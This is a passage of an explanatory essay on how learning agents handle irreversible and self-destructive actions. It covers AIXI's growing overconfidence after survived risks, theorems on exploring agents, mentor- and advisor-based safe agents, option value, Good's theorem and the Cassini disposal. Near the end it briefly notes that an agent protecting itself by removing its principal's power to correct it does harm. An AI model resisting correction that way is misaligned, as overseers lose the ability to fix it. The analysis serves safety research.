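If AIXI is in a safe world, its estimated chance of dying correctly falls to zero (Theorem 9). In a risky world, every risk it survives shifts its belief away from the true world and towards the safe twin (Theorem 10). No observation can reverse this shift, because only AIXI's own death would be evidence for the risky world over its twin.

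Suppose that the robot's work has a 0.2 chance of destroying it each day, and that the robot starts out undecided between this world and its safe twin. Each day of survival multiplies the odds of the risky world by 0.8:

| Days survived | Belief in the risky world | Estimated chance of destruction the next day | True chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
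| 10 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.01 |

The higher the daily risk in the risky world, the faster a surviving robot becomes confident that it is not in that world. If the daily risk were 0.5, the robot's belief in the risky world would drop to 0.03 after five days, instead of 0.25.

The robot's reasoning is sound. If 1,000 robots start in the risky world and 1,000 in the safe one, about 107 of the first group and all 1,000 of the second are left after ten days. Just under 10 per cent of the survivors are then in the risky world, which matches the probability each survivor assigns to being there. Their beliefs are right on average, provided that the even split at the start was right. But the 107 are badly wrong about their own situation, and further experience will only make them more wrong. Their owner can recognise the danger by counting the 893 burnt-out robots.

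Theorem 11 shows that AIXI's estimated chance of dying tends to zero over time, even in a risky world and whatever actions it takes. The proof relies on AIXI's preference for short programs, so the result does not cover similar agents with other priors. It also holds only in the limit, and a robot with a constant daily risk of 0.2 is certain to be destroyed before then. The shift in the table matters more in practice because it takes only days.

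This applies only to risks that the agent actually takes. Martin and colleagues also describe an agent at the edge of a cliff, where staying put is safe and jumping is fatal. As long as the agent never jumps, the risky world and its twin without the danger would produce the same observations, so the agent's belief in the danger does not change. As they put it, "AIXI learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal." Unlike an agent that takes risks and survives, the careful agent keeps its doubt. But if the drop is only a step, it will never find that out.

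### Assuming that every mistake can be undone

Most reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the world is ergodic. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) defines an ergodic world as one in which a suitable policy can get from any state to any other with probability 1. In an ergodic pumping station, the robot could always recover from burning out its processor. The paper points out that an algorithm built on wrong assumptions about noise often does only slightly worse in practice, but one that relies on ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it disregards the possibility of catastrophic failure.

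*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows with a small example that some assumption is unavoidable. In one environment, an agent earns 1 per step as long as it takes action *a*, but if it ever takes action *b*, it falls into a trap and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles, and the agent does not know which environment it is in. If its first action is *a* with probability *q*, it falls into the trap on that step with probability 1 − *q* in the first environment and *q* in the second, so in at least one of them its chance of ruin is one half or more. Greater intelligence does not help, because the agent has no evidence about which environment it is in before it acts.

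Researchers often avoid this problem by resetting the agent after each trial, as in a computer game. Kosoy notes that algorithms designed for such conditions explore at random and eventually enter every trap they encounter. Other researchers judge an agent only by how well it does from the state it has reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls the two-action example the "Heaven or Hell" problem and objects that this standard counts an agent in Hell as successful, since no action there is better than any other.

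### Agents that try everything

Cohen and colleagues show that even asymptotic optimality, a lenient standard, can lead to an agent's destruction. They call an agent strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment with computable probabilities, its expected reward converges with probability 1 to the best that any policy could achieve from the same position. For a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, only the average of this gap over time has to approach zero.

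Their theorem uses one more definition and one assumption:

- **Accessible infinitely often.** An event has this property if a recognisable situation keeps recurring in which the agent could bring the event about. More exactly, some computable policy, followed for a fixed number of steps from that situation, must cause the event with at least a fixed probability ε above zero.
- **No Heaven.** In the agent's true environment, no course of action has a value that approaches the maximum, which would mean almost perfect rewards from then on. Perfect rewards now and then are compatible with this assumption.

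By the theorem, if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment with no Heaven, then any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. So the agent will either be destroyed or lose the ability to reach destruction, which Cohen and colleagues call being incapacitated.

Suppose that the robot can send a surge through its own circuits every day, but stops for good after some number of tries. Some computable environment matches everything the robot has seen, except that one more surge would bring perfect rewards forever. In that environment, the robot falls short of the best policy every day, because by assumption its present rewards are not close to perfect. This contradicts the guarantee that it becomes optimal in every computable environment. The robot must therefore keep trying the surge, and every other computable plan, infinitely often. If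 each surge has at least a 1 per cent chance of destroying it, its chance of surviving them all is zero.

The result is slightly weaker for weakly asymptotically optimal agents. The event either happens or stops being *regularly* accessible, meaning that opportunities for it no longer make up a lasting share of the agent's time.

The theorem does not depend on a particular definition of destruction, but incapacity is harder to interpret. If somebody bricks up the switch for the surge, the robot loses very little. Cohen and colleagues accept that a chess program that cannot destroy itself is not incapacitated in any ordinary sense, but they argue that an autopilot could not become completely unable to destroy itself without losing much of its normal ability.

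The theorem also doesn't specify when this happens, so an agent might work safely for a very long time first. It applies only to agents guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal in every computable environment. A designer can avoid this result by giving up that guarantee. AIXI, for example, is not asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring.

Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a simple Bayesian agent. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent assigns probability one half to that step never coming. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 forever has value 1, trying action 1 once at the start has a value of 0.59, against 0.50 for never trying it. If the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and gets 0, the probability that the rewards will never start rises to 102/103. Another try then has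 a value of at most 0.46, so the agent stops trying action 1.

Nothing in this example is fatal. If a failed try destroyed the agent, it would do best never to try, because the chance that the date has already come never quite reaches one half. The agent might then miss a lifetime of better rewards, but Cohen and colleagues consider its decision to stop exploring reasonable given their theorem.

### Agents that never leave the path

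An agent can also stop exploring far too early. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examine how AIXI's behaviour depends on the programming language used to measure program length. For an agent that only predicts, this choice hardly matters in the long run because it changes the number of errors by at most a constant. But AIXI also acts, and it does not explore enough to correct for a bad choice of language.

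"Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality" describes a "dogmatic prior", which can be built for any computable policy, however poor. This prior gives a very high probability to environments in which any departure from the policy leads to "hell", where the reward is zero forever. With this prior, AIXI follows the policy as long as the policy's expected rewards do not fall too close to zero.

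For example, suppose the policy is to stand still, which earns the robot 0.02 per day because it props open a door. If the robot assigns probability 0.99 to any movement leading to hell, and rewards cannot exceed 1, moving is worth at most 0.01 per day on average. The robot therefore stands still forever, even if clearing valves would have earned 0.9. Its belief in hell never weakens because, like the agent at the cliff edge, it never tries the action that would test its belief. Ring and Orseau's survival agent, which stops exploring to avoid a one-day interruption, is in much the same position.

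Leike and Hutter's result means that a prior can cover every computable environment and still be dogmatic. A dogmatic prior would arise only through bad luck or an adversary's choice of language, and nobody would give a robot one on purpose. Leike and Hutter also prove that every policy, including standing still, is Pareto optimal in this class of environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some.

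They suggest adding an extra incentive to explore, such as a drive to gain information. This would free the robot, but it would also bring back the earlier danger. Two of the asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, BayesExp and Inq, explore this way, and the theorem applies to both. An agent on its own cannot reliably tell an imaginary trap from a real one, so it needs information it can get without risking itself.

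### Letting a mentor explore

Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee that never explores by itself. To learn, it lets a mentor choose the next actions and observes what happens. The mentor may be a person or an existing program that people trust.

Mentee holds probabilities over possible environments and over possible policies of the mentor. At each step it calculates how much it expects watching the mentor to change these probabilities, and it is more likely to defer to the mentor when that change is larger. Since it starts with only a finite amount to learn, its probability of deferring tends to zero (Theorem 3). By then it can accurately predict how much reward the mentor's policy would earn, so it will switch to that policy if its own is worse. In the long run it therefore earns at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same position, provided its planning horizon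 stays bounded (Theorem 4).

The test of Mentee used a grid of 100 squares. Some squares, all at least five moves from the start, held dispensers that gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.75. Each square had a 0.2 chance of holding a trap that gave a reward of −30 forever, so a path through five unknown squares had a 0.33 chance of avoiding every trap. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random.

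Over 20 runs, Mentee had a higher average reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents: BayesExp, Inq and a Thompson sampling agent. The Thompson sampling agent repeatedly picks an environment at random from its beliefs and acts as if that were the true one. All three explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to its mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps.

The comparison gives Mentee an advantage, since none of its rivals had access to anyone who knew the traps. That access does not explain why Mentee beat the mentor, though. Mentee learned where the dispensers were from a mentor that was not looking for them. The mentor's aimless movement also sometimes led Mentee away from a dispenser it had already found.

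Cohen and colleagues chose a mentor that takes actions over one that only vetoes bad ones, because a mentor may never stumble on a long, complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet may fail to recognise the danger when an agent starts on it. Mentee's exploration is safe, but the rest of its behaviour has no such guarantee. When it isn't deferring to the mentor, it maximises expected reward, and if it generalises badly from what it has seen, it may itself follow a sequence that leads to disaster.

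### Preparing for the worst plausible world

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) addresses this gap with an agent that is cautious whenever it acts for itself. The agent selects its models of the world from most to least probable until their combined probability exceeds a fixed threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

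Suppose that the maintenance robot has three models of a jammed valve. With probability 0.6 the cause is limescale, and the surge is worth 1. With probability 0.3 it is light rust, and the surge is worth 0.9. With probability 0.1 it is heavy rust, and the surge is worth nothing. The wrench is worth 0.7 in every case. The surge has an expected value of 0.87, so an agent that maximises expected utility would use it. The pessimist's choice depends on β:

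| β | Models considered | Worst case for the surge | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Limescale | 1 | Surge |
| 0.8 | Limescale, light rust | 0.9 | Surge |
| 0.95 | All three | 0 | Wrench |

A very pessimistic agent acting alone might become as rigid as one with a dogmatic prior, but a mentor prevents this. The agent repeatedly draws a model of the world and a model of the mentor at random from its beliefs, and calculates how much reward the mentor would get. It defers to the mentor if this exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero. As with Mentee, the agent's performance approaches at least the mentor's, and its probability of deferring tends to zero.

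The main safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent Theorem. For any event within a chosen class of complexity, a designer can set the models and β so that, with a probability as close to 1 as desired, the agent never causes that event unless it has already happened while the mentor was choosing the actions. Designers do not have to define the event, which matters because they cannot list every way in which a robot might wreck itself or a pumping station.

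The designer still has to choose β, and the theorem establishes only that a high enough value exists for each event. A value that is too high can also be harmful. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments by Gaskett from 2003 in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good. Survival can also falsely reassure a pessimistic agent. Suppose the agent initially assigns equal probability to a world with a daily accident risk of 0.2 and an otherwise identical world without that risk, and its mentor does the risky work without an accident. With β at 0.95, the agent stops considering the risky world after 14 days. Pessimism is most useful for actions that nobody has tried, because no accident-free record has yet reduced the agent's doubt.

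Cohen and Hutter's agent is also an idealisation. In general, no computer could calculate the agent's beliefs in a reasonable time, although Cohen and Hutter hope that approximations would keep some of its caution.

### Delegating and asking for help

Mentee and the pessimistic agent are guaranteed only to match how the mentor would do from whatever state they end up in, a standard that even an agent in a trap can meet. Kosoy's delegative agent has a stronger guarantee, which counts losses from the beginning.

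On each round, this agent either acts or delegates to an advisor and observes what the advisor does. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's behaviour. It picks one at random according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, and then picks again. If any hypothesis still on the list implies that the advisor would never take the action the agent is about to take in this state, the agent delegates instead.

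The check works because Kosoy assumes that the advisor never enters a trap, so any action the advisor might take is safe. The robot may use the surge once the advisor might use it under every remaining hypothesis. The advisor must also take the best action with probability greater than some ε, but ε can be small, so the agent can end up performing far better than its advisor. If the agent's planning horizon becomes 10,000 times longer, Kosoy's bound on its average loss shrinks by a factor of ten, while the number of delegations grows only about tenfold.

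These figures hold for finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions. A real robot rarely meets exactly the same situation twice, so it has to judge whether advice about one situation applies to another. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies this problem and first shows that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of occasions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its mentor never would.

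Their construction can be illustrated with a robot that reads a gauge whose range is divided into 10,000 sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a risk of catastrophe of at most 1 in 20,000. Knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help identify it in any other. If the robot asks only 1,000 questions over a million rounds, it has to guess in at least nine sections out of ten. It makes roughly 450,000 wrong guesses with an average risk of 1 in 40,000, which leaves it about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding catastrophe.

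The agent can do better if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, which excludes a separate arbitrary rule for every section. Plaut and colleagues also assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor would take in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one. Their agent learns a policy from the mentor's answers and usually follows it. It asks for help if the present situation is too different from every earlier one in which the mentor chose the action the agent is about to take. Learning the policy makes mistakes rare, and asking for help limits how much risk each one adds. As the run gets longer, the total extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor tends to zero, and so does the share of rounds on which the agent asks for help.

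The 2024 agent only has to avoid catastrophe, which a robot could often do by standing still. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in environments with irreversible actions and infinitely many states. They compare the agent with a mentor that starts in the same state but chooses its own actions, so an agent that enters Hell does badly by this measure if the mentor would have stayed out, even if the agent then acts as well as it can.

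The drawback is that the agent must ask many questions. Ignoring constants, the share of rounds on which it asks shrinks in proportion to *T* to the power of −1/(2*n* + 2), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Over a million rounds, this is about 3 per cent for one dimension but 53 per cent for ten. The agent must also measure perfectly how unfamiliar a situation is, which Plaut and colleagues acknowledge is a major unsolved problem.

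The four proposals ask for different things from the helper:

| Agent | Assumption about the helper | Other main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mentee (Cohen and colleagues) | Will not cause the harm in question, but may be far from optimal | The true environment and the mentor's policy are among the agent's hypotheses |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | Follows some policy among the agent's hypotheses; its skill sets the minimum performance | The true environment is among the hypotheses, and true rewards stay above a fixed minimum |
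| Delegative agent (Kosoy) | Never enters a trap, and sometimes takes the best action | Finite numbers of hypotheses, states and actions |
| Agent that asks when unsure (Plaut and colleagues) | Follows a fixed policy from a learnable class; the agent is only guaranteed to be about as good | Advice carries over to similar situations, and the agent can detect unfamiliar ones |

In each case the helper has to know something about fatal actions that the agent does not. If the mentor has never seen a surge destroy a processor and would willingly use one, Mentee may learn to do the same. With such a mentor, Kosoy's safety check approves an action it should block, and the pessimist can no longer rely on a precedent of avoiding the action once the mentor has taken it. Plaut and colleagues say that the helper should almost always be safe, and suggest in their 2024 paper that it may be better to avoid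 applications where no such helper exists.

An agent must also be willing to ask. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) argue that common tests discourage this in language-model agents, which use software tools on a person's behalf. An agent that correctly guesses a missing record number gets full marks, while one that stops to check may run out of steps and get none. They propose a separate layer of software that blocks an action until the agent has the information and permission it needs. In a preliminary test with 144 scenarios and seven families of models, this layer blocked 87.5 to 91 per cent of hazardous actions, and usability on authorised tasks was 75 to 92 per cent.

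*Learning When Not to Learn* offers an algorithm for an agent that has nobody to ask and must choose between acting and abstaining. The agent acts only in situations that are fairly close to what it knows and that past results have not shown to be harmful. It widens this trusted region when it has more rounds ahead. If situations are drawn from a fixed distribution, its average loss relative to the best possible choices tends to zero. Because it learns nothing from abstaining, it has to take some risks, but it takes them where a mistake can only be moderately bad. It needs no mentor because its designer has already supplied a policy that works in familiar situations and the assurance that doing nothing is safe, which is much of what a mentor would know.

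## The value of staying able to learn and correct mistakes

An agent that asks a mentor before taking an irreversible action has to wait for the answer, and may lose the opportunity in the meantime. In the 1970s, economists studying land that an owner can develop but never restore worked out when such a delay is worthwhile. The simpleton gambit has the same structure, because accepting it is irreversible, while an agent that declines may be able to accept later.

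### Option value

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that uncertainty about an activity's environmental costs can lower its net benefit, so that an efficient policy restricts the activity. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restated the argument as a two-period choice. A landowner decides now whether to develop a tract of land, and development is permanent. At the start of the second period, the owner learns what the land is worth in each use and can decide again if it is still undeveloped.

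Suppose that a farm on the land would be worth 120 from next year on. The forest now standing there will turn out to be worth either 200 or 20, with equal probability. Its expected value is 110, so an owner who compares averages clears it. An owner who waits will keep the forest if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20, which gives 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 120 = 160. The difference of 40 is the option value, the extra worth of keeping a choice open because the owner may learn something before choosing. In general,

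option value = E[max(values)] − max(E[values])

where E stands for the expected value. The first term belongs to an owner who learns and then chooses, and the second to an owner who chooses without learning. Fisher shows that the difference is never negative. It also does not depend on any dislike of risk, since the owner in the example simply averages.

The gain from acting now can outweigh the option value of waiting. If clearing the forest this year would bring in an extra harvest worth 50, clearing at once would be worth 170, and the owner should do it.

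Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. A planner who replaces every uncertain value with its average makes irreversible decisions more often than is optimal, even if the planner is indifferent to risk. Henry called this the irreversibility effect.

According to OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter on environmental cost-benefit analysis, the effect requires uncertainty, irreversibility and a chance to learn by waiting. Fisher explains that postponing a decision helps only if information will arrive, and that information helps only if the decision can still change. A simpleton might receive perfect observations forever and still be unable to use them.

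The size of the option value depends on the case. The OECD chapter cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions about what forests are worth. By contrast, in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the implied price of giving up a year's learning was more than 75 per cent of what people would pay for the improvement.

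These results are simplest for all-or-nothing choices. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) examine choices of degree, such as how many machines a firm should buy before it knows the price of its product, when it can hire workers afterwards. If workers are a poor enough substitute for machines, the prospect of learning the price can lead the firm to buy more machines, even though it cannot resell them. Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect still holds in such cases under a better definition of flexibility, and that the true exceptions are probably unimportant in practice. Self-destruction is all or nothing, so the simple result applies. A robot deciding how many of its ten sensors to sacrifice is more like the firm, and would have to do the full calculation.

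### Why free information never lowers expected utility

The landowner waits for information that will arrive anyway, but an agent can often seek it out. A theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 shows why it should, if the information is free. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the theorem to a puzzle about betting. One probability that a horse will win is based only on the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, and another is based on everything the bettor knows. The puzzle is why the bettor should prefer the second, since each may be correct relative to its own evidence.

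Good answered by comparing expected utilities. Suppose that the agent facing the gambit puts the probability of a genuine offer at 0.7, and can run a free test that always gives the right answer. As before, declining is worth 60, accepting a genuine offer 100 and accepting a false one nothing. Each cell below is the probability of a test result multiplied by the utility of an action given that result:

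| Action | Test shows "genuine" | Test shows "false" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | 70 | 0 | 70 |
| Decline | 42 | 18 | 60 |
| Better action for each result | 70 | 18 | 88 |

An agent that ignores the test has to pick one row, and the better row is worth 70. An agent that uses the test can pick the better cell in each column, which is worth 88. The same holds for any number of actions *j* and results *k*. If f(j, k) is the entry in the table, then

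Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

because choosing separately in each column includes the possibility of choosing the same row every time. The two sides are equal only if one action is best whatever the test shows, so that the test cannot change the decision. When the test is unreliable, the entries change but the argument does not. Torsell names several people who had a version of the result before Good, among them Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note and Janina Hosiasson in 1931.

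Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* sets out the proof's assumptions, one of which is that the test leaves the world as it was. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it. The maintenance robot would make the same mistake if it sent a surge through its processor to test whether a surge would burn it out.

The proof also assumes that the agent will respond sensibly to what it learns. In another of Skyrms's examples, a prisoner expects a captor to insert a brain worm that will make the prisoner believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows. The prisoner has no reason to want the experiment. Skyrms reports a proof by Paul Graves that the theorem still holds when an observation only shifts the agent's probabilities without making anything certain. But the agent has to trust the coming shift. If it learned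 now that it would later put the probability of a genuine offer at 0.9, it would have to put it at 0.9 already. A robot that expects the surge to scramble its arithmetic cannot trust the shift in this way, so intact sensors are of little use to it.

Finally, the theorem depends on the decision theory. Skyrms shows that it fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it would indicate about the world, including things the action cannot affect. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a visible $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone. If the predictor is right 70 per cent of the time, taking one box has an evidential expected value of $700,000, and taking both has one of $301,000. If the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing, it will refuse.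 It would take both boxes whatever it saw, since the extra $1,000 is certain, and taking both is evidence that the opaque box is empty.

*Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* concludes from the proof's presuppositions that an informed decision does not always have at least as much expected utility as an uninformed one. Wheeler describes a piece of Bayesian lore that keeps the principle by holding that learning has a hidden downside in the apparent exceptions. On either view, the agent should work out how gathering information will affect it and the world before it decides to gather any.

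### Paying to check the offer

Information is rarely free. Suppose that the same agent can find out for certain whether the offer is genuine, at a cost of 5, and that the offer will still be open afterwards. It will then accept if the offer is genuine and decline if it is false. With *p* as the probability that the offer is genuine, its three choices are worth:

- accept now: 100p
- decline: 60
- check first: 100p + 60(1 − p) − 5 = 55 + 40p

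| p | Accept now | Decline | Check first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 10 | 60 | 59 | Decline |
| 0.30 | 30 | 60 | 67 | Check |
| 0.60 | 60 | 60 | 79 | Check |
| 0.70 | 70 | 60 | 83 | Check |
| 0.90 | 90 | 60 | 91 | Check |
| 0.95 | 95 | 60 | 93 | Accept now |

At p = 0.7, an agent that overlooks the option to check accepts at once and expects 70, when checking first would give it an expected 83. Accepting at once is best only when 100p is greater than 55 + 40p, so p must be above about 0.92 instead of 0.60. The break-even formula still holds, but the figure of 60 for declining did not include the value of being able to check and then accept.

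The general condition for accepting without a check is easy to derive. Let *k* be the cost of the check. If the offer is genuine, the agent ends up with G either way, so skipping the check saves only *k*. If the offer is false, skipping the check costs the agent C − L. When checking is a worthwhile alternative at all, the agent should therefore skip it only if

k > (1 − p)(C − L), or p > 1 − k/(C − L)

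This condition does not depend on the size of the promise. Raising G from 100 to 200 lowers the ordinary break-even probability from 0.60 to 0.30, but the agent should still check first unless p is above 0.92. A bigger promise is a reason to take the offer more seriously, but not to skip the check. If a genuine offer is worth only 65, a check that lowers the payoff by 5 is never worthwhile, because the agent could gain at most 5 from the offer.

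A less reliable test weakens the effect. The table below gives its value at p = 0.7, for a test that costs 5 and is equally accurate on genuine and false offers:

| Accuracy of the test | Value of checking at p = 0.7 | Probability above which the agent should accept at once |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 83 | 0.92 |
| 90% | 78.4 | 0.84 |
| 55% | 65 | 0.60 |
| 50% (pure chance) | 65 | 0.60 |

The 55 per cent test provides some information, but not enough to change the agent's choice. A result of "genuine" raises the probability from 0.70 to 0.74, and a result of "false" lowers it to 0.66. Both are above 0.60, so the agent would accept in either case and lose 5 by testing. If the agent can learn nothing that would change its choice, the option value is zero and the threshold returns to its original value. The OECD chapter likewise concludes that delay has no benefit if nobody can resolve the ignorance.

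Delay can also lose the offer. If a genuine offer has probability *s* of still being open after the check, checking is worth 55 + 40ps. At p = 0.7, this beats the 70 from accepting at once only if s is above about 0.54. An agent should be suspicious of an offer that expires just before anyone could examine it, since someone making a false offer has a reason to set such a deadline. But some deadlines are real, like the flood that will reach the maintenance robot tonight.

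An agent can overdo this kind of caution. At p = 0.7, three useless checks reduce the expected value of accepting to 55, which is less than the agent would have had by declining at the outset. *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* makes the general point that an agent should probably act now if the action seems good and it does not expect its relevant knowledge to improve enough to make up for the delay.

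### The fallibilist argument

These calculations all concern things the agent knows it might learn. A broader argument for staying able to learn starts from fallibilism, the view that any belief may be mistaken.

In 1898 the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce proposed what he called the first rule of reason. The rule, as given on the quotation site Quotewise, is that anyone who wants to learn must desire to learn and must not be satisfied with what they already incline to think. He drew a corollary from it, "Do not block the way of inquiry," which people often confuse with the rule itself, as Pelkey notes in *Emptiness and desire in the first rule of logic*. The physicist David Deutsch raises a related principle in a passage also on Quotewise, asking whether the imperative "not to destroy the means of correcting mistakes" might be the only moral imperative, from which all the others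 follow.

Neither principle mentions an agent that ends itself, but together they suggest this argument:

1. Any of the agent's beliefs may be mistaken, including its belief that the action is worth taking and its estimate of the odds.
2. Correcting a mistake takes something that can still notice it, work out what went wrong and act differently.
3. A self-destructive action ends the agent's ability to do these things, and a capability-destroying action may end it too.
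4. If taking the action is a mistake, the agent therefore cannot correct it. If declining is a mistake, the agent usually can, by taking the action later.
5. Between two mistakes that are otherwise about equally likely and equally bad, the agent should risk the one it can correct.

It follows that an agent should demand more evidence for a self-destructive action than for a reversible one that looks equally good.

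Deutsch holds a strong form of the opening premise. In Nautilus' *Why It's Good To Be Wrong* (2013), he argues that a fallible thinker can't fall back on being probably right, because the estimate of that probability may also be wrong. Deutsch (2019) adds that any ability based on guessing needs a way to correct the guesses, since most of them will be wrong at first, and that Bayesian updating is inadequate for this. Updating only moves probability among hypotheses the agent already has. If a robot lists only limescale and rust, updating on what it learns from tapping the pipe will never lead it to consider that the surge might start a fire. But if the robot is still running tomorrow, it might think of the fire itself or hear about it from somebody.

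The figure of 83 for checking first leaves out discoveries of this sort, so it may be too low, but nobody can say by how much. An agent that gave great weight to discoveries it could not describe would never do anything irreversible, because there might always be another to make. It seems reasonable to give them some weight when the situation is unfamiliar or the agent's list of explanations has recently turned out to be incomplete, and less when the same list has worked well for years.

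The argument also does not justify a prohibition, although Deutsch's wording sounds like one. Its last step applies only to mistakes that are otherwise about equal, and they often are not. At p = 0.999 and G = 100, accepting the gambit has an expected value of 99.9. An agent that followed a rule against ever destroying the means of correction would get 60 instead, and would avoid only a one-in-1,000 chance of error. The premises support requiring stronger evidence before destroying those means, as does the calculation of option value.

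Staying able to correct mistakes is useful only to an agent that tries to find them. Ring and Orseau's survival agent and Leike and Hutter's agent with a dogmatic prior both stop exploring. They obey Deutsch's principle because they destroy nothing, but they break Peirce's rule against being satisfied with what one already believes. Under the formula for option value, keeping a choice open adds no value if the agent will never reconsider it.

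Deutsch's essay suggests that people should make potentially fatal mistakes in theory or in the laboratory whenever they can, and so "let our theories die in our place", a phrase Deutsch takes from the philosopher Karl Popper. The robot could test the surge on a spare motor or simulate it. Deutsch concedes that this is not always possible, such as when an enemy is about to attack, and the flood puts the robot in that position.

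### Correction from outside, and later selves that choose badly

A mistake that the agent cannot correct stays uncorrected only if nobody else can correct it. Deutsch's own examples of error correction are mostly institutions, such as a free press, elections and the tradition of criticism in science, which outlast their individual members. Suppose thirty pumping stations use the same design of robot, and one robot burns itself out while its owner records the result. That robot can no longer correct anything, but its owner has learned something that can help the other twenty-nine avoid the same mistake.

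Whether the agent survives therefore doesn't settle whose ability to correct mistakes matters. If the robot's utility depends only on its own future work, the owner's records add nothing to that utility once the robot is destroyed. But if its purpose is to keep the country's pumps running, the information may be well worth the loss of the robot. An agent can even do harm by protecting itself, if it does so by taking away its principal's power to correct it.

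The other weak point is the agent's later self, which has to use the option well. Skyrms gives the example of a compulsive loser, who learns correctly from every experiment and then picks the worst action available. Few agents are that bad, but an agent can allow for a later self that sometimes errs. Suppose that after a perfect check it will choose wrongly with probability *e*, declining a genuine offer or accepting a false one. At p = 0.7 the right choice is worth 88 on average and the wrong one 42, so checking is worth

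88(1 − e) + 42e − 5 = 83 − 46e

This is better than accepting at once as long as e is below about 0.28. Keeping the option is therefore worthwhile even if the later self is quite incompetent. It would not be worthwhile if the later self had different aims, or were in the steep decline that Tětek and colleagues found possible for agents that make small planning mistakes. An agent facing either prospect should check early, or leave the choice to somebody it trusts more than its future self.

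### The Cassini spacecraft

NASA destroyed its working Cassini spacecraft to preserve the chance to learn something later. Cassini left Earth in 1997 and entered orbit around Saturn in 2004. According to NASA, its main discoveries included a global ocean inside the moon Enceladus, with signs of hydrothermal activity, and seas of liquid methane on the moon Titan. Both moons might have conditions suitable for life.

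By then the fuel was running low, and *Why the Cassini Mission to Saturn Must End in a Fiery Dive* reports that the mission's second extension, in 2010, would use up what remained. Preston Dyches of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory explained there that burning up the spacecraft in Saturn's atmosphere was the safest way to dispose of it, because it left no chance of hardy microbes aboard later contaminating Enceladus. The European Space Agency's *Cassini grand finale* (2017) gives the same reason, that the mission had to avoid contaminating any moon that might suit life. Cassini entered the atmosphere and disintegrated on 15 September 2017.

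Smithsonian Magazine's *How Scientists Engineered Cassini's Final Demise* describes several other endings the planners considered. They ruled out a crash into Saturn's rings because it would be hard to prove that no debris would reach Titan or Enceladus. They rejected a voyage to another planet because so many questions about Saturn were still open. Leaving Cassini in a long orbit around Saturn was risky because Titan's gravity could disturb the orbit and one day send the spacecraft into one of the moons.

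Option value favours waiting only if the agent will still be able to take the postponed action later. Putting off the decision by leaving Cassini in the long orbit would have destroyed nothing, but controllers could steer the spacecraft only while it had fuel. After that, they could neither dispose of it safely nor keep it off the moons. The OECD chapter describes a similar difficulty in climate policy, where spending on prevention is hard to recover but warming during a delay is also hard to undo.

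The two losses were also very unequal. A spacecraft without fuel would have returned little more data, and *Cassini's Death Dive Will Protect 2 Possibly Life-Supporting Saturn Moons* (2017) notes that the mission was about to end regardless. Contamination could have permanently spoiled the search for life on Enceladus, because a later probe that found microbes there might be unable to tell whether they had come from Earth. With invented numbers, if further observations were worth 2 and a clean Enceladus 1,000, a one in 500 risk of contamination would be enough to cancel the value of the observations. The controllers also used the end of the mission to gather new data. A NASA fact sheet (2017) describes 22 final weekly dives between Saturn and its rings, a region no mission had explored, with new data to come until the last moments.

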